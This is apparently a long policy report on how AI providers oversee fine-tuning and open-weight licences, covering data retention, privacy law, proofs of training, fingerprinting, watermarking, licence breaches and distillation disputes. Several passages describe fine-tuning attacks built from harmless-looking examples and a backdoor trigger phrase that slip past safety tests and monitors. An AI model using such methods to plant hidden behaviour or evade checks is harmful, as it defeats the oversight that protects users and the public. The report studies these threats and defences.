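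The current terms of OpenAI, Microsoft and Thinking Machines Lab are closer on training than on storage and access.

| | OpenAI | Microsoft | Thinking Machines Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long it keeps training files | Until the customer deletes them or they expire | Until the customer deletes them | As long as necessary to provide the service |
| What it keeps to detect abuse | Logs that may include requests and answers, normally for up to 30 days | Requests and answers, for human review | No separate rule |
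| Who may read customers' content | Staff, unless the customer's arrangement excludes human review | Authorised employees, once its systems have flagged requests or answers | Employees and contractors who need access |
| Whether it trains its own models on the content | Only if the customer opts in | Only with the customer's permission | No |

OpenAI's strictest privacy option, Zero Data Retention, protects the health firm's everyday requests better than its training file. Under this option, OpenAI does not keep requests and answers after processing them. But fine-tuning jobs and uploaded files are not eligible, so OpenAI stores them until the customer deletes them. The firm would be wise to set an expiry date for the file or delete it when training ends.

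Microsoft says its human reviewers retrieve individual flagged requests from secure workstations after a manager approves access. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are located there too. Customers who qualify can opt out of human review and the storage that goes with it, and can confirm in their account settings that logging is off. Automatic review may continue, and if it detects signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review.

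These rules cover requests and answers. Microsoft promises not to store training data in connection with the safety evaluation, but it does not promise that nobody will look at it. The evaluation page is labelled "preview", and Microsoft's terms for previews of generative AI services let authorised employees review data that has triggered its automated systems, unless the documentation expressly rules this out. The health firm should ask Microsoft for a written answer on whether employees could review its training data.

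Customers also have to watch for changes to a provider's privacy statements. In September 2024, Microsoft stated on its privacy page that it stored requests and answers for up to 30 days. Simon (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, noticed that this statement was gone. The current page gives no retention period.

Thinking Machines Lab makes the firmest commitment on training, promising not to use customers' content to develop or improve its technology. But its data agreement lets it anonymise personal data and use the result for its own purposes, which is hard to reconcile with that promise. The agreement also lists OpenAI's moderation service as a subcontractor, so OpenAI may screen some data from customers who chose Tinker partly to keep their data away from OpenAI.

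If Thinking Machines Lab mishandled a file, the customer might recover little. The terms cap most liability at the previous 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater, and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. They make exceptions for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and violations of the law. A careless breach of confidentiality could cost a small customer with a valuable trade secret far more than the cap.

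### The GDPR and health data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A host is normally a processor. Thinking Machines Lab's data agreement makes the customer the controller and the company the processor. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* describes Microsoft as the processor of requests and answers for models it hosts in this way. If the health firm handles messages for clinics, it may be a processor too, with the clinics as controllers, and would then need their authorisation to use a host.

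A host acting as a processor may generally use personal data only on the instructions of the controller, in this case the customer. Training a model for the customer fits this rule easily, but reading the customer's data to check for breaches of the host's terms fits less well, because that purpose is the host's own. A processor that decides on its own purposes becomes a controller for that part of the work and needs its own legal basis. A careful host would therefore write the safety checks into the customer's instructions. If monitoring became a legal duty, as some have proposed, hosts would have another basis for it.

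The GDPR gives health data extra protection by prohibiting its processing unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or the provision of health care by people bound to secrecy. An exception that lets a clinic answer a patient's message might not let an AI company's abuse team read it. The AI company's customer could ask patients for consent, but it would have to explain that strangers might read their messages to check the customer's behaviour, and some patients would refuse.

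In the United States, a company that handles identifiable patient information for a clinic usually has to sign a business associate agreement, which binds it to federal health privacy rules. OpenAI offers one, but it applies only to eligible parts of the service. OpenAI says customers with this agreement may send patient information under Zero Data Retention or two other retention arrangements, but fine-tuning is not eligible for any of the three. The firm should not upload patient messages for training until OpenAI confirms in writing that the agreement covers them. Tinker's standard terms ban health information altogether.

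### The case for inspection

Anthropic has made the fullest public argument for keeping customers' data, although it concerns requests to a finished model. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, since 9 June 2026 the company has kept requests to its most capable models, and their answers, for 30 days, even for organisations that previously had zero retention. Anthropic argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a request in the hope that one works, and each may look harmless alone. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also be spread over many requests.

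The same argument applies at least as well to fine-tuning, because the attacks that Egler and colleagues studied used examples that looked harmless individually. A host that scans and deletes examples one at a time, without considering the whole file, will miss these attacks. Victims of scams and cyberattacks also have an interest in these checks, and they are not party to the contract that protects the customer's privacy.

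Anthropic tries to limit the intrusion. By default, its staff cannot read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when automatic systems flag one, and a tamper-proof log records every access. The company normally deletes the data after 30 days. It has also started telling some organisations that they may use its Fable models with zero retention, so it does not treat the retention rule as necessary for every customer.

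Microsoft warns that its detection of abuse may be less accurate without human review, which supports part of the argument. A reviewer can also help an innocent customer. A person who opens Cohen's file will quickly see that the violence comes from film dialogue, while an automatic system may keep rejecting the file.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), however, argues that compulsory retention conflicts with many organisations' security obligations and their commitments to the people they serve. Stored data can leak, and a court can order its disclosure. The host may also compete with its customers, and a reviewer who sees a trade secret may remember it even if the host keeps a promise not to train on customers' data.

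Inspection makes most sense for a closed model that is much more capable than any open-weight model an abuser could train unobserved. For a model with modest capabilities that drafts replies to patients, inspection reduces privacy about as much but has much less benefit.

### Automatic checks that staff cannot read

Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's alternative, looks for patterns across related requests without giving OpenAI's staff access to the text. The customer stores the content on its own infrastructure, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. Automated systems examine the content. If they detect a risk, OpenAI receives a category and a severity level, while the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI can then restrict the customer's access without reading the content. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception, and OpenAI keeps them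 for manual review.

Software still has to read the text, so customers have to trust that it reports only what OpenAI says it does. The base-rate problem also remains. In the example of 10,000 jobs, OpenAI would receive about 109 signals and couldn't tell the 9 abusive customers from the 100 innocent ones. Customers may share their data to appeal, so an innocent hospital could have to choose between losing the service and disclosing the records it was trying to protect. An abusive customer could decline to share its data.

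This is still an improvement, because the customer decides whether to disclose anything and can pick out the relevant passages. However, the system covers only requests and answers. OpenAI's table of eligible services excludes fine-tuning jobs and uploaded files, so the system would not protect the health firm's training data.

The firm can reduce what it exposes by removing personal details before it uploads the file. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model that finds and masks such details in text and can run on the customer's own machines. Masking barely weakens the safety check, since a scanner can detect dangerous advice without the patient's name. But a rare illness and the name of a small town may still identify somebody after the filter has removed the obvious details. Masking names also doesn't protect a company's secret source code.

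Keeping the data only briefly limits the damage from a later leak, although it does not stop anyone from reading the data during training. It also destroys evidence: if the firm's model harms a patient a year later, the host will not be able to examine the file, and the firm may struggle to show that the file was harmless. A simple remedy is for the host to keep a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. If the firm keeps the data, it can later prove which file it uploaded.

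### Testing only the finished model

A host could also skip the training data and test only the model. This is probably the right approach for accidental loss of safeguards. If training on patient messages has weakened the model's refusals, testing it with a good set of harmful prompts should reveal this without anyone reading the messages.

The standard safety test is much less effective against deliberate abuse. In the experiment by Egler and colleagues, the test alone caught 19.4% of the attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. That is about a third of what the agent caught with the data and all its other tools. Qi and colleagues found the same weakness in 2023. They trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that looked reasonably safe, giving harmful answers to 4.2% of the ordinary test prompts, but the rate rose to 63.3% when they added a secret phrase.

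Tests of the model can also miss harmful data that nobody has tried to hide. *CANARY* (2026) describes an experiment that mixed harmful medical advice into a model's training data. Even with a method that amplifies the signal, tests first detected the problem when harmful examples made up 7.5% of the data (750 in a file of 10,000). At that level, the model gave harmful answers to 4 of 30 prompts (13.3%), so a larger test might have detected the problem sooner. Training on a harmless legal persona or on random text produced no harmful answers.

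*CANARY*'s own detector examines the model's internal states instead of its answers, and it did not flag the harmless training either. A host could run such a detector without opening the customer's file, which makes it attractive for sensitive data. It needs testing on many more kinds of honest customer before anyone relies on it, for the same reason that five harmless models were too few to test the auditing agent.

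Testing only the model can still expose private data, since a fine-tuned model can sometimes repeat passages from its training data. But a host is far less likely to see a patient's message by asking the model standard questions than by reading the training file.

### Secure hardware and proofs of training

Confidential computing would let a host check the data without seeing it. The customer encrypts its file and sends it to a machine with a protected area that the host's staff cannot look into. In a process called remote attestation, the chip signs a statement of exactly which program is running there. If it is the program the customer agreed to, the customer's software releases the key. The program then scans the file, trains the model and tests it, and the host learns only whether the job passed.

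Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that OpenAI began a pilot in November with a small group of business customers, whose requests and the models' answers stay encrypted while isolated hardware processes them. The pilot does not cover fine-tuning, which would also require protecting a whole training file and the new weights.

In the 2026 talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work in this area, argues that such hardware can support strong safety checks without routine human access. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult because the customer has to approve every change to the scanner. A host that finds a new kind of attack wants to update its scanner the same day, while a hospital's security team may want a month to examine the new version. Customers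 also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

A cryptographic proof of training would remove the need to trust the hardware. The party that trains the model would prove mathematically that particular weights resulted from running an agreed procedure on a file with a particular fingerprint, and anyone could check the proof without seeing the file. The proof could also show that the training included the provider's safety examples, or that an agreed scanner had passed every line of the file.

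The difficulty is that producing a proof takes many times as much computation as the calculation it covers. Full fine-tuning takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so training a model with 8 billion weights on a million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁶ operations. A graphics processor that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in two minutes. If the proof took 1,000 times as much work, it would need 33 hours on the same processor, and at 10,000 times it would need two weeks. A hospital might accept that much extra computation for a small adapter job, but it would not for a large one.

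The developer can instead save the model at every training step and let an auditor repeat a random sample of the steps, which takes less computation. If the developer had falsified 1% of the steps, checking 300 of them would expose the fraud about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But the auditor needs the data for each step it repeats. With 16 examples in a step, 300 steps would reveal up to 4,800 patient messages, which defeats much of the purpose.

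Cryptographic proofs would be most useful when a firm downloads the weights and trains them on its own premises, where the provider currently sees nothing. The firm could then prove that it had followed a safety condition without sharing any of its training data. The provider would still have to choose the scanner carefully, because a proof that one of the 2023 moderation tools had passed the file would be correct but almost useless.

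## Finding breaches and acting on them

A provider that has released its weights can examine what people publish afterwards, but it cannot inspect their training data. If the health-software firm puts its fine-tuned model online, the provider can read the page, download the files and prompt the model, as anyone can. The provider will probably never learn of a model that the firm runs only on its own servers for its own staff.

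### What developers declare

Developers who upload a model to Hugging Face can state its licence, its base model and its training data. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that 29.6% of the 1.9 million models on the site in August 2025 named a base model and 7.1% named their training datasets. Some of the models that named no base were not built on one, so nobody knows how many developers left theirs out. A provider that searches the site for descendants of its model will find only those whose developers named it as the base.

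For these models it is easy to compare the derived model's licence with its parent's. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found 320,065 pairs of a parent model and a model derived from it in a snapshot of 1.86 million models. The licence differed in 14.98% of the pairs, or about 48,000. The 20 most common licences can be ordered so that 84% of the changes go from an earlier licence to a later one, with Google's Gemma licence first and four Llama licences among the next seven. When developers dropped the Gemma licence, they mostly chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, although Google requires them to pass its terms on.

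Laufer and colleagues describe this as a drift from restrictive licences to permissive ones, which is broadly right but somewhat oversimplified. The general OpenRAIL label comes sixteenth in their order, after MIT and Apache 2.0, which suggests that developers switched from those licences to OpenRAIL more often than the reverse. A new label is also not always a breach, because OpenRAIL-M lets distributors choose their own terms if they include the restrictions, and the label alone doesn't show whether they did.

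Terms seem to disappear much faster when people build models into software. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub, a site for sharing source code, for Python programs that used any of about 9,000 models with more than 20 likes. They analysed each program to confirm that it loaded the model and did not just mention it in a comment. They checked the model's and the project's licences against a table of compatible licences. The licences conflicted in 35.5% of the 362,424 links between a model and a project. Only 0.4% of projects that used a model with an AI-specific licence had a licence of that kind themselves.

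The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the choice of compatibility table. Under two older tables, only 1.1% and 3.2% of links conflict. Most of the difference comes from a single rule, under which a permissively licensed project conflicts with a model that has an AI-specific licence. Without those cases, the rate would be 5.3%.

That rule makes sense if the project distributes the model without its terms. But a developer can put the MIT License on their own code and still include Meta's licence for the model. Many programs contain no model and download one from Hugging Face when somebody runs them. The study is therefore good evidence that the licences seldom match, but much weaker evidence of how many projects breached a licence.

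In a 2026 study, Jewitt and colleagues avoided part of this problem by looking for the required text itself. People who pass on work under the MIT, Apache or BSD licences must include the licence text and keep its notices. Of 4,077 models with one of these labels, 4.2% had the full licence text and 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. On GitHub, 74.2% of 16,408 applications had both. Large organisations did no better than hobbyists. Among the 15 with the most followers on Hugging Face, 7 of 462 models and datasets had both.

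Jewitt and colleagues then traced the few models that did have both into applications. Only 121 of the 2,104 links from model to application (5.75%) preserved the model's notice. Applications that only download a model may not have to include its notice, so counting all the other links as breaches would probably overstate the total.

These terms are among the least demanding in common use, since they require only a text file. It seems unlikely that so many developers are defying them on purpose. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the pull towards openness outweighs developers' fear of legal action, but carelessness would produce much the same pattern. About 30% of the derivative models they studied had pages containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". GitHub's better record also suggests that site design matters, because its users expect a licence file in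 every project, while Hugging Face requests one but doesn't require it.

### Recognising a model without its label

If the third party in the health example downloads the firm's model and renames it without disclosing its origin, the provider can compare the weights. It calculates the correlation between corresponding weights in the two models, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for unrelated models. Ordinary fine-tuning changes each weight only slightly, so the correlation usually stays close to 1. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, chance typically gives a correlation of around 1/4,096, or 0.0002, so even a value of 0.05 would be about 200 times the chance level.

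Someone who wants to hide that one model was derived from another can reorder the model's units and the weights that connect them without changing its answers. Simply comparing weights then fails until the provider works out the new order. The method also requires access to the weights, so it cannot be used on a product available only over the internet. It cannot detect distillation into a model from another family, because the two share no weights.

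Fingerprinting works through the model's answers instead. Before release, the provider trains the model to give particular odd answers to a few secret prompts. Suppose there are ten prompts, and the provider picks each answer at random from 1,000 words. An unrelated model has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving any one of these answers, and the chance that it gets three or more right is roughly

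120 × (1/1,000)³ ≈ 0.00000012

or one in eight million. The fingerprint would therefore still be convincing if fine-tuning had erased seven of the ten answers. The provider should record a cryptographic hash of the list before release, because otherwise a defendant could say that it had searched for strange answers afterwards and called them a fingerprint. Each prompt is also of limited use once the provider has revealed it, since the defendant can train the answer away or block the prompt.

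A fingerprint that is the same in every copy identifies the model but not the person who leaked or relabelled it. If the provider releases weights to people who apply for them, it can plant different fingerprint prompts in each applicant's copy and trace a leaked copy to the applicant who received it.

Watermarking marks the text a model writes. At each step, software uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the possible next tokens into two halves, then makes the tokens in one half slightly more likely. Ordinary text contains about 50% of these favoured tokens. Anyone with the key can count them and calculate how far the count is from chance:

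z = (favoured tokens − T/2) / √(T/4)

where T is the number of tokens in the text. If 130 of 200 tokens are favoured, z is about 4.2, and unmarked text would score that high about once in 90,000 tries.

The watermark is normally a separate step in the software that runs the model, so people who download the weights can leave it out. It is more useful to companies that keep their weights private and worry about distillation. A model trained on a large amount of watermarked text can learn a weaker version of the same preference. If 52% of the tokens in its own text are favoured, the provider needs about 11,000 tokens to reach the same z, and can easily collect that many from a public chatbot. Rewriting or translating the answers before training weakens the trace.

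All three methods can show where a model or its training data probably came from, but not that anyone used it for something the licence forbids. If the licence bans medical advice, the provider needs an example of the third party's model giving some. It can get one by posing as a patient if the product is public, but not if a hospital uses the product internally. A breach is even harder to prove when the ban depends on an intention to harm others.

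A match may not show who is at fault. The third party might have taken the model from the firm under a mistaken Apache licence label and believed it was free to use. If the match comes from a watermark, the developer might have taken the training text from a public website and never accepted the provider's terms.

Breaches of the safety conditions discussed earlier are easier to prove. If the firm had to keep its model's rate of harmful answers within two percentage points of the original's, the provider could download the published version, run the test and have its evidence the same day.

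### From an email to a lawsuit

If the provider finds that the firm has labelled its version Apache 2.0 and left out the use restrictions, the simplest response is to ask the firm to correct the page. This could be enough in most cases, since Jewitt and colleagues reported in 2025 that a different choice of licence would resolve 86.4% of the conflicts they found between models and applications. But a correction doesn't reach the third party, who has already downloaded the mislabelled model. Unless the firm kept a list of recipients, it may have no way to tell them.

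If the firm ignores the request, the provider can ask the hosting site to remove the model. In March 2023, after the weights of its first Llama model leaked, Meta got GitHub to take down a program for downloading them, but copies continued to circulate. Removal makes a model harder to find and warns people who might have built on it. It works best within the first few hours, before many people have a copy. In the usual takedown notice under US law, the sender must claim to own a copyright, which is doubtful for weights.

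A host can also suspend the customer's account. This works immediately on an honest customer whose product depends on the service, but a determined customer can return under another name.

If a firm breaches the licence on weights it has downloaded, the provider can terminate the licence where the terms allow. The firm keeps a working copy, but the termination may matter to a hospital that wants to buy its product, or to an investor whose lawyers check the firm's licences. A small firm with few such customers could carry on as before.

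A provider's last step is to sue. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that providers had suspended some accounts but that none had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms. They thought openly available image generators such as Stable Diffusion had provided perfect test cases, because the licences almost universally prohibited sexual images of people who had not consented, and many users made them anyway. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney, not a model provider, sued the owners of websites that misused such models.

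Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that lawsuits are expensive, but note that the providers are some of the largest companies in the world. They suspect that providers avoid suing because they might lose. A loss would also make the terms harder to enforce against everyone, including the careful companies that now comply voluntarily, so a provider may prefer not to test the terms in court.

Microsoft came close to being an exception in December 2024, when it sued ten unnamed people. It accused them of using stolen customer credentials to get around the safeguards of its Azure OpenAI service, and a federal court allowed it to seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft based the case mainly on laws against computer fraud and similar wrongs. The defendants were alleged intruders, so the case is a poor guide to enforcement against a customer or licensee who breaks a use restriction.

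Henderson and Lemley's finding appears to hold in late 2026, at least for widely reported cases, since a small suit or a private arbitration could easily have gone unnoticed. In two prominent disputes that year, the providers had unusually good evidence against well-resourced opponents, but their public responses did not include a claim for damages.

### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes software for programmers, launched a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning a base model in its announcement. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), users spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company, which confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

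Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 under a modified MIT License with one extra condition, which cozypet quotes in *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*. A commercial product that uses the model or a derivative must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" in its interface if it has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Cursor's interface displayed "Composer 2". In November 2025, the company had announced annualized revenue of over $1 billion, or about $83 million a month, well above the $20 million threshold.

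Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, replied that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base and that Cursor was following the licence. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi in the announcement. Dataconomy quotes both posts. The licence covers derivatives and makes no exception for those that took a lot of further training, so Robinson's point about computing power has little bearing on it, though it helps to explain why Composer 2 performed differently from Kimi.

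Moonshot's official account congratulated Cursor rather than objecting, and said it was proud to have provided the foundation. In the same post, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot said that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

Under the published licence alone, Cursor appears to have been in breach. But a provider can grant different rights in a private contract, and only the companies involved know whether one waived the display requirement here. Judging by its statement, Moonshot probably did not feel wronged, or at least did not think a dispute was worth pursuing. Its model had just received free publicity from a successful American product.

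The case shows how much detection can depend on luck. People recognised the model because Cursor had left its name in place. Cursor had not published Composer 2's weights, so outsiders could not have compared them with Kimi's. Without the name, they would have had only the answers of a model that had been through a great deal of further training. Moonshot might have learned of the connection from Fireworks, but other users would not have.

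It also shows that enforcement is up to the provider. Users found the omission and complained publicly, but they had no right to enforce a licence between other parties. That matters little for an attribution clause, which mainly benefits Moonshot, but it would matter more if a provider overlooked a missing safety test because the offender was a valuable partner.

### The distillation dispute

The other dispute concerns the bans on training with outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly used resellers who mix such requests with those of ordinary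 customers.

Anthropic identified the laboratories from internet addresses, details attached to the requests, and information from other companies that had seen the same activity. Some of DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times, and Anthropic says it traced them to particular researchers. Anthropic detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

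This is fairly detailed evidence of who was asking, although outsiders cannot check it without Anthropic's records. It is weaker evidence of what they did with the answers, because a provider can see the questions and answers but not the training, and must infer the purpose from the pattern of requests. Thousands of near-identical prompts about one narrow skill are suspicious, especially if they ask the model to write out its reasoning step by step. Breaches of the rules on false accounts and regional access are easier to establish, because they are complete before any training starts.

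The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to their importance, because fine-tuning does not need much data. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges may still matter, even though MiniMax's total was much larger. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), which reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes one example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

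Published papers like that one may be better evidence than any provider's records, since developers describe in them which models they trained and on what data. A provider with such a paper would not need a fingerprint to bring a test case. According to the same review, Alibaba's researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. OpenAI's restriction on training competing models has some exceptions, but Alibaba is plainly a competitor.

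The US government took up the companies' complaint. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" in an April 2026 memo, quoted in ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further and accused six companies in a joint advisory (2026): DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy, say the Chinese government was probably aware of it, and list the American models each company allegedly used.

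Parts of that list don't fit the accusation. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after the original R1 and V3 came out. The claim might be true of later updates to V3, but the dates are wrong as written. The models that Moonshot allegedly distilled include gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released under Apache 2.0. That licence does not forbid distillation, so it is unclear what terms Moonshot would have broken by distilling it. These problems are a reason to want the underlying evidence, though they do not show that the main accusation is false.

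The companies have said little. None of the three that Anthropic accused in February had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and Alibaba did not answer Reuters's questions in November. The most direct reply came from Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, after Kratsios claimed in July that Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi"偷师"Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports that Xia joked that if the accusation were true, Moonshot would have set a Guinness world record by building a frontier model in 15 days, arguing that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July.

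If those dates are right, this is a good argument against the claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's outputs. It is weaker against the narrower claim that Moonshot added some Fable data near the end, because a company could collect answers and fine-tune a nearly finished model in two weeks. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that several outside researchers also objected that the government had not produced evidence.

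Chinese officials have defended distillation. The commerce ministry called the September accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A spokesperson said that companies everywhere use the technique, that some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and that China would retaliate if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as smears, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026).

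Both sides agree that distillation is a normal technique, and Anthropic says it is legitimate when a laboratory distils its own models. They disagree about permission, which weakens the ministry's comparison. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, so an American company that distils it has the owner's consent, whereas Anthropic had refused consent and tried to keep Chinese customers out altogether. Still, Chinese officials have some reason to say that breaking a company's terms is not theft. A US official told Reuters that, at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to stealing intellectual property, but made no firm commitment.

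The same official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

Anthropic's main sanction has been to ban accounts, with limited success. It admits that resellers replace banned accounts with new ones, and that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. In February it announced better detection, stricter identity checks and more sharing of information with other companies. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges from May to July to Alibaba alone, more than nine times the February total for three companies. The increase may only reflect better detection, but the bans clearly had not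 stopped the practice.

American companies now coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to Fudan University. The security agencies want them to compare records across AI companies, cloud services and resellers, because a campaign spread over several of these may look harmless to each one. This would probably help, but it would also give more companies information about customers.

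The agencies also recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful for training. Unlike a ban, this doesn't alert suspects, who might otherwise open a new account, but innocent customers won't know to complain either. If the health firm used a closed model to draft replies, it would send thousands of similar requests on a narrow subject, which is part of the pattern Anthropic looks for. A provider that wrongly suspected the firm could be giving its patients worse answers without the firm or the patients knowing.

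## Whether courts would enforce the terms

Suppose the provider sues the health-software firm and can prove that the firm broke the licence on the model it downloaded. Providers have so far avoided such suits, so the provider's lawyers would have to argue from cases about telephone listings, song lyrics and model railways. Henderson and Lemley reviewed many of these cases in a study of AI terms of use and concluded that most of the terms would be hard to enforce, especially on open weights.

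They argue that a copyright licence gives permission to do something the owner could otherwise forbid, such as copying a program, so if there is no copyright in the weights, nobody needs permission to copy them. The provider can then rely only on promises that particular people made to it, and federal law may prevent it from enforcing some of those.

### Copyright in weights

US copyright protects original expression by a human author, but not procedures, systems or methods of operation, however original they are. Henderson and Lemley think model weights probably aren't a human author's original expression and probably fall into one of the excluded categories.

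The authorship argument rests on a comparison between training a model and prompting one. The US Copyright Office said in 2023 that someone who merely prompts an image generator is like a client instructing an artist, because the software determines what the picture looks like. Developers choose the training data and method, but the training software sets each of the billions of weights, so their control over any one weight is at least as remote as a prompter's control over a brush stroke. The argument from function is that the weights are the part of the model that turns a request into an answer, so a court could treat them as a procedure.

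The best counterexample is object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. It is hard for people to read, yet US courts have given it copyright protection since the 1980s. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of code a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form.

That argument is good, but it doesn't settle the matter. The US statute defines a computer program broadly, as instructions used "directly or indirectly" to bring about a result, and copyright requires very little creativity. Developers also shape a chat model by writing and selecting thousands of example answers, and Henderson and Lemley accept that developers can train a model to take a particular political viewpoint. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court in March 2025 upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture, but the applicant had named a machine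 as the sole author. A model provider would be unlikely to say that its engineers contributed nothing.

A provider could also claim copyright in the software that runs the weights or in the training dataset. The software probably qualifies, but the firm can load the same weights with somebody else's software. The dataset might qualify as a compilation if people selected its contents creatively, which is difficult to argue for a filtered copy of most of the public web. Even if the dataset qualifies, Henderson and Lemley doubt that a model is similar enough to its dataset to count as a derivative of it.

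A provider could deliberately train its model to memorise text the provider owns, and then argue that every copy of the weights contains a copy of that text. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any provider would try this, because authors who sue AI companies make the same argument. European courts disagreed about the argument in November 2025. The High Court in London held that the weights of Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because the weights did not store the photographs. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised. The Munich reasoning would help a provider that had planted its own text, but would also expose it to claims from anyone else whose work the model had memorised.

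### Conditions and promises

Even if copyright protects weights, not every breach of the licence infringes it. Some terms are conditions, which limit the permission itself. If a licence allows people to distribute copies only with a certain notice, someone who distributes copies without the notice has no permission to do so and infringes the copyright. Other terms are promises, which lawyers call covenants. Someone who breaks one has breached a contract but may still have permission to copy.

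What the provider can win depends on whether the claim is for copyright infringement or breach of contract. A US court can award damages for infringement without proof of loss, if the owner registered the work in time. For breach of contract, the provider normally recovers only what the breach cost it, which may be nothing if it gave the model away. A provider that also sells commercial licences is better placed to show a loss. In *Artifex v. Hancom* (2017), a dispute over software available under either the GPL or a paid licence, a California federal judge allowed a jury to use the price of the paid licence to measure the loss.

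*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) is the leading American decision in favour of open-source licences. Robert Jacobsen managed a project that made free software for controlling model trains. A company copied some of the project's files into a commercial product, but didn't keep the authors' names or describe its changes, both of which the licence required. The appeals court held that these requirements were conditions of the licence, so Jacobsen could sue for copyright infringement even though he charged nothing for the software. Providers of AI models can fairly point out that people once doubted whether open-source licences were enforceable too.

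But Jacobsen had a copyright in his software. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) that a condition must also concern something that copyright controls. Players who used a program to play World of Warcraft for them broke the game's terms but did not infringe copyright, because the breach had nothing to do with copying, altering or distributing the game.

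On that reasoning, OpenRAIL-M's ban on medical advice would probably count as a promise, since copyright doesn't control giving advice. It does control fine-tuning, which makes an altered copy, and releasing the result, which distributes that copy. A clause that lets the firm release its version only if it passes a safety test could therefore fare better in court, because it is closer to the terms in *Jacobsen* than a ban on bad uses is.

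### Who has agreed to the contract

Without copyright, the provider must rely on a contract, which requires the user's agreement. US courts readily enforce terms that a user accepts by clicking a box, but usually refuse to enforce terms that are only available through a link on a website. Many sign-up pages fall in between, with a notice near the button saying that anyone who continues accepts the terms. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the Ninth Circuit treated enforceability in such cases as uncertain and dependent on the page's design.

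Henderson and Lemley consider this requirement easy to meet, and people who download Llama from its official source already have to click to accept the licence. The health-software firm accepted it this way, so the provider can sue the firm for breach of contract.

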